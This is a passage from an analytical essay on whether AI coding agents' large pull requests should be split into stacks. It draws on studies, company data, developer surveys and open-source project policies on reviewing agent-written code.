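*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all in popular Python projects. Most of the differences were small in practice. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely.

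These results don't necessarily contradict Watanabe and colleagues' finding that Claude Code's pull requests added twice as many lines. They compared each developer's work with and without one agent, while Ogenrwot and Businge compared five agents with a general group of human pull requests, which may have come from different projects and involved different tasks. Whether agents' pull requests look large depends heavily on the agents studied and the human work used for comparison.

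More importantly, these records mostly describe small jobs. Half of the Claude Code pull requests added 48 lines or fewer, which is too few to be worth splitting into a stack, and half of those that merged did so within 75 minutes. GitHub's product-search patch, with 1,721 changed lines, is a different kind of task, and agents have become much better at long tasks since the researchers collected their data in 2025. The two comparisons from 2026 also measure the size of merged pull requests only, so they leave out any patch that a project rejected for being too large.

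To study agents' stacks from these records, researchers would need to know which pull requests agents wrote and which ones belonged together. Belhouchette and colleagues recorded the links between changes but didn't separate agents' work from people's, and the studies of agent pull requests didn't record the links. GitHub's own stacking feature should make it easier to collect both. The most useful measures would be the time from the first layer's upload to the last layer's merge, and the number of repairs the merged code needed afterwards.

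### Two company datasets that disagree

Companies' records cover private code, where agents may do larger jobs than in open-source projects. Two large datasets show that reviews have become slower as companies use more AI. Whether pull requests have become bigger matters a great deal for stacks, but only one of the datasets shows an increase.

According to the blog post *AI Coding Creates a PR Review Bottleneck*, Faros AI, a company that sells tools for analysing engineering work, tracked 1,255 teams and found that those with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review times grew by 91%. Another post, *AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck*, describes what appear to be the same results and adds that each pull request was more than twice the size. Together, these figures imply that reviewers faced about four times as much code. If the figures are right, oversized patches look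 like an obvious cause of the delay, and splitting them looks like an obvious remedy.

But teams that use a lot of AI may differ from other teams in many ways. *Agentic Code Review* describes a similar comparison by the analytics company GitClear, and GitClear's Bill Harding warns that the stronger developers were concentrated in the group that used AI.

The economists Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a method that handles this problem better. Their data come from customers of Jellyfish, another engineering analytics company. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. If review time rose by ten hours at the first firm and by two at the others, the estimated effect would be eight hours. This removes any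 fixed difference between the firms, but it still assumes that the firms would have followed similar paths without agents.

Chen and Stratton have published more than one version of their study. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports its figures on reviews. The 14 November version covers 655 firms up to August, and Woodruff (2026) reports its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

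| Change with AI use | Faros AI | Chen and Stratton, August | Chen and Stratton, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +98% | +23% | +35.7% |
| Lines of code | – | +30% | +44% |
| Size of each pull request | More than doubled | No significant change | – |
| Review time | +91% | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | – | +35% | +38.6% |
| Pull requests sent back for changes | – | From 13% to 25% | – |

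Woodruff's November version gives no figure for pull request size, but its 44% rise in lines of code and 35.7% rise in pull requests imply roughly 6% more lines per pull request. The August figures also imply about 6%. Both are far below the doubling in the Faros data.

The two datasets may conflict less than they seem to. Faros singled out teams with high adoption, whereas Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including developers who hardly used the agents. A few huge patches could have little effect on that average. If 6% of pull requests doubled in size and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by only 6%.

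However, a few huge patches can't easily explain the rise in requested changes. Before firms adopted agents, reviewers sent back about 13% of pull requests. Even if they had then sent back every one of the 6% that had doubled in size, the overall share would have risen by about five percentage points, but it rose by 12. Reviewers must also have been sending back many more pull requests of ordinary size.

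At least one company's records look more like those from Faros. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and each reviewer handled about twice as many. The human reviews that remained were increasingly approvals without comment. Reviewers commented more in Chen and Stratton's data, but an average over hundreds of firms can include some where reviewers read more carefully and others where they have largely given up on careful reading.

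### Large patches or poor drafts

If pull requests have stayed about the same size but reviewers send back twice as many, the quality of the drafts may be the problem, as Pipeline Mag concludes. This fits Chen and Stratton's model, in which AI can increase the amount of code while lowering its quality. Dividing a poor draft into five layers doesn't improve it. If an agent has misunderstood who may read a private wish list, for example, all five layers will contain the same mistake.

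The extra requests may have other explanations. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after outages. Such rules would increase the number of requested changes even if the code were no worse. Developers may also check their own work less before submitting it, now that they can produce another version so easily. Woodruff notes that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, which could mean either that reviewers became stricter or that they catch most of the additional faults.

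Pull request size didn't change, so growth in size probably didn't cause the slowdown. Splitting could still help, because pull requests may already have been too large for careful review before agents arrived.

Splitting could add to the delay where too few people can review the code. Developers in the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported difficulty with the volume of reviews. In the November data, the wait for approval was 59.9% longer, and people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. On the junior engineer's project, only one person could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week. If they approved five layers in one sitting, the stack would add little time. But if they found a fault in the bottom layer and had to approve the corrected layers again, the author might wait another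 week.

Stacking can also make a team's own statistics misleading. Jellyfish reports that 18 of its engineers more than doubled their number of pull requests after it turned on AI code review, without writing more code. If so, their average pull request must have shrunk by more than half. Stacking would likewise raise the count, since a feature split into five layers becomes five pull requests. The median review time per pull request could fall too, even if the feature took just as long to ship.

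The gains are much smaller in finished work, which is a better measure. Chen and Stratton's August version found no significant increase in completed tasks after firms adopted agents, and the November version found a borderline increase of 13.7%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) likewise found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that only part of the extra coding led to more released software, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. Review is one likely bottleneck, but deciding what to build and testing it with customers also take human time.

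A team can use its own records to find out whether the size or the quality of agent changes is the bigger problem. It could take 50 agent pull requests that reviewers sent back and sort them by the reason given. If reviewers mostly couldn't follow the change, or found unrelated edits in it, smaller layers should help. If they mostly found wrong behaviour or a poor design, splitting the finished patch would leave those faults in place. Planning the layers first might still save some work, because a reviewer could reject a bad design before the agent built on it.

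## Surveys of developers and reports from teams

Reviewers at one large company encounter oversized pull requests more often than any other problem they were asked about, but few pick a size limit as the best remedy. These findings come from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a November 2026 study in which Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses. The researchers don't name the company, but it is presumably Microsoft, where three of them work and Newman was an intern.

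### Where smaller changes rank

Overly large pull requests ranked first among the 21 review problems in the survey, and 47% of respondents had this problem at least half the time. Among those who had worked before AI-written code arrived, 60% said it now happened more often and 13% said less often.

The survey also listed 14 ways of coping with the load, apart from AI review tools. Respondents marked the ones they had used or seen used, then chose the two that helped most.

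| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Third column ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Require changes to be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
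| Send pull requests to the right reviewers | 26% | 12% | 46% |
| Block pull requests above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 61% |

Blocking large pull requests tied for seventh with two other strategies. But respondents could presumably choose only strategies they had come across, and few had come across this one. The last column roughly adjusts for that and puts blocking about fourth of the 14. The exact rank means little, because the published percentages are rounded and anyone who knew only two strategies would have had both in their top two. Still, blocking seems to rank low mainly because few teams do it, rather than because the teams that do are dissatisfied with it.

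The survey had no questions about stacks. When a team blocks a pull request, its author can stack the work, open several independent pull requests or delete code that the feature doesn't need.

The most popular strategies work well with stacking, especially when the stack is planned first. An author can check five single-purpose layers more easily than one long patch. One engineering manager asks the team to write down the design and the reasons for it, then keep that plan with the change. A stack's plan could serve the same purpose if it gives reasons as well as listing the layers. Writing down unwritten rules, such as who checks permissions, could also prevent some cross-layer faults.

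Some of the interviews are less encouraging. One developer could produce five pull requests a day, but then had to answer comments, restart builds and "babysit" each one. A five-layer stack could create the same work for a single feature. Another developer mentioned pressure to merge three pull requests a week for performance reviews, a target that could be met by splitting one feature. On a third developer's team, several pull requests that depended on one another were open at the same time, and nobody could tell what merging them would do, though a stack would at least have made their order clear.

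### Faster reviews and a queue that stays long

Teams would have less reason to split large changes if AI reviewers could clear the review queue, and AI review is already common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot alone accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% had personally used AI to review code. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster, while 11% said they had become slower.

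Yet respondents who used AI review more, or saw more of its comments, did not find it easier to keep up. Those who had used it themselves found it slightly harder. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025), which reports that the company's AI reviewer helped engineers complete pull requests sooner.

A developer can spend more time reviewing overall even when each review is faster. Suppose a developer reviews ten pull requests a week at an hour each. If an AI reviewer cuts each review to 40 minutes but colleagues now submit 16 pull requests a week, the developer's weekly reviewing time rises from ten hours to ten hours and 40 minutes.

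Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. And 93% of respondents had seen comments from an AI review bot, which left few people who hadn't to compare them with. So the survey shows that the difficulty persists despite widespread use of AI review, but it doesn't show that AI review fails to help.

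### What people can report about their own reviews

A second survey, by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders at many companies in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

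CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if review looks overloaded. Kerner doesn't say how LeadDev found its respondents, and people who struggle with reviews may have been more likely to answer. Even a random sample of this size would give the 45% figure a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Smaller diffs could help the 58% of respondents who said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail. But only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. Splitting a change doesn't add that context and can remove some of it.

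Developers are a good source on how burdened they feel, what they have tried and how confident they are, but a weaker one on quantities. In the LeadDev survey, 67% said pull requests had grown, whereas the company records that Chen and Stratton studied show little change in average size. Respondents may remember the largest pull requests best.

The answers also depend on who is asked. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees because they reviewed a lot of code, and these reviewers complained that code authors kept repeating mistakes. Randomly sampled survey respondents said on balance that this happened less often than before AI. A company-wide average could therefore understate how much the busiest reviewers need smaller changes.

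Surveys are least informative about whether splitting a change helps reviewers catch more faults. Di Biase and colleagues' experiment showed that people can prefer a split change without finding more faults in it. Many teams couldn't tell whether their reviewers catch more, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production.

### Work that arrives in hundreds of pieces

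*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 migrations, which are internal changes to an existing system that often repeat a similar edit in many places. Three developers carried them out over a year, submitting 595 changes that contained 93,574 edits, or about 15 changes per migration and 157 edits per change. A language model generated 74.45% of the changes. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand.

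That estimate compares the new method as a whole with the old one, so it can't show whether dividing the work helped. But it shows that a few people can get a very large amount of machine-written code submitted in pieces. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), Google already had special infrastructure for large-scale changes before it used language models for them. The paper's measure of total migration time also includes finding the places to change, reviewing the code and rolling it out. A team without such infrastructure may save less.

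A migration also divides differently from a feature. Suppose the shop wants to replace an old date library that 300 files use. It has to add the new library, then convert the files, then remove the old library, and these three steps could form a stack. But the 300 conversions mostly don't depend on one another, so a team can spread them over many independent pull requests. If it stacked those too, a review disagreement about one file would hold up every file above it.

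Dividing work doesn't reduce the amount of code that someone has to read. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl libraries describes reviewing and merging an agent's work. The agent couldn't merge anything, and the maintainer was "the bottleneck by design". The total averages about 27 pull requests a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take more than four and a half hours every day, including weekends, a pace few reviewers could keep up for long. The maintainer reports rejecting wrong approaches and asking for missing explanations, so the approvals were not automatic.

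### When open-source projects push back

Volunteers run many open-source projects and can decline to review a large patch. *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl* records one such refusal. A contributor to StaticCompiler.jl, which compiles programs written in the Julia language, submitted a huge AI-written pull request that did many different things. The maintainer closed it and invited separate pull requests, such as one that only upgraded the project to a newer version of Julia.

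Another participant tested one of the new features, meant to detect when a program allocates memory. It recognised one way of creating an array but missed the simple `[1,2,3]`. The participant pointed out that this fault blocked everything else in the pull request, and that once the contributor fixed it, other unrelated faults would do the same. With separate pull requests, the upgrade could have merged while the contributor repaired the memory check. A stack would have given only part of this benefit, because a faulty layer still blocks every layer above it.

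The main complaint, though, was that the contributor hadn't read the code closely enough, not that the change was too large. They hadn't noticed that a function that was supposed to estimate a number always returned 2, and splitting the change wouldn't have fixed that.

A dispute in the OCaml community in November 2025 was more about timing. A contributor had used Claude and Codex to make the OCaml compiler produce debugging information, without writing any code by hand. The contributor called the change "massive" in *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!* before submitting it. One reply advised showing the idea to experts before spending more time on it, because it would affect so much of the compiler. Another said that a team was already preparing similar work and invited the contributor to help.

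In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a contributor submitted a pull request, and a developer replied that an existing effort would also produce a large diff and would take time to get into OCaml. The contributor had found that several projects wanted discussion and agreement before any code. That didn't suit this way of working with AI, so the contributor decided to build new projects alone instead.

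One of the contributor's early commit messages lists seven components, including line numbers, a string table and configuration settings, so an agent could probably have split the patch. But the stack would still have been for a feature that other people were already building. If the contributor had first shown the OCaml developers a plan for the layers, the developers could have pointed out the overlap before the agent wrote any code.

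Under the policy of the compiler project LLVM, contributors must read all AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone else to review it, and newcomers should start with small contributions. The adopted policy doesn't define "small" with a number, but in a draft posted as *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, newcomers were asked to stay below 150 added lines, not counting tests. Its author admitted that the number was "completely arbitrary". One developer objected that a newcomer might have good reason to submit a much longer change, such as code that a company had already reviewed internally.

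An agent could have met the draft limit by splitting 3,000 lines into a stack of 20 pull requests with 150 lines each, but LLVM's reviewers would still have had 3,000 lines to read. LLVM's main test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time needed to review it, and it would make sense to apply that test to the whole stack. The policy also bans agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval, so an agent couldn't open the 20 pull requests on its own.

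### Letting agents review the whole patch

Anthropic sells a code review tool that can review large changes without splitting them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how several agents search a pull request for bugs at the same time, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

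Before Anthropic used the system on its own code, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments. The figure is now 54%. The results vary a great deal with size:

| Size of pull request | Share with at least one finding | Average findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 changed lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 changed lines | 84% | 7.5 |

The agents found more per line in the small pull requests, with at least ten findings per 1,000 lines compared with at most 7.5 in the large ones. This does not show that splitting a change helps the agents, because the two groups contain different code, and a short fix may touch riskier code than a long new feature does. The layers of Devin's authentication stack, at 394 to 781 lines, also fall between the two groups in size. To find out whether splitting helps, Anthropic would have to run the agents on the same change both whole and split.

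Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed. More comments also don't necessarily mean fewer faults in the finished code.

If the agents work as well as Anthropic reports, a team has less need to split a patch just to find bugs, but it may still want to split it so that the person approving it can understand the design. It is then probably best to have agents review the whole patch, fix what they find, and then divide it into layers, because fixing seven or eight bugs in one patch is much simpler than fixing them across a stack. Newman and colleagues' respondents also favoured early checks, and of 14 ways to use AI review, they ranked having authors run it before human review as the most helpful.

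Stacking also adds merges, which can strain a company's systems. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, until source control became its biggest development bottleneck and it moved to its own system. Few teams merge on that scale, but for a company that does, splitting every large feature into five pull requests would noticeably increase the load.

### Reviewing fewer changes

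Perhaps people shouldn't review most of these changes. In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) argues that the author of a change is responsible for its quality and should check it with agents before submitting it. The author should then use the description to ask colleagues about specific points, such as the name of a new public interface or the risk in changing a default setting. Bakker would merge the change without further review if the author has no questions, the tests are good, and the team trusts its members.

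An author can put three questions at the top of a single large pull request and direct reviewers to the relevant lines. This removes much of the reason for stacking, although Bakker doesn't discuss stacks. Stacking would still be useful when one part needs a long discussion that shouldn't hold up the layers below it.

Authors can ask only about risks they have noticed, which limits this approach. For the wish-list stack, a good question would have been "`load_list` leaves permission checks to its callers. Is that safe?" An author who thought to ask it would probably have found the missing check without a reviewer's help. Many authors may not know their code that well. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change when asked, while 26% said this happened less often.

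How much this matters depends on the project. *Agentic Code Review* suggests considering how much damage a fault could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on an application with no users has little reason to review in layers, while a team that maintains a payment system for years has far more. The essay also cites company data in which 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review, apparently because reviewers couldn't keep up. Bakker at least proposes choosing deliberately what to skip.

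Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. When engineers ship risky changes without asking for human review, it sends their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, authorisation rules, database schemas and shared interfaces.

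Stacks make it easier to sort changes by risk, since a team can send the database layer to its owner and let a small change to the screen through. But sorting each layer separately could also let the wish-list fault through, because the download layer changes no authorisation rule or schema and would probably count as low-risk. A team that reviews by risk should therefore judge the stack by what the finished feature can do.
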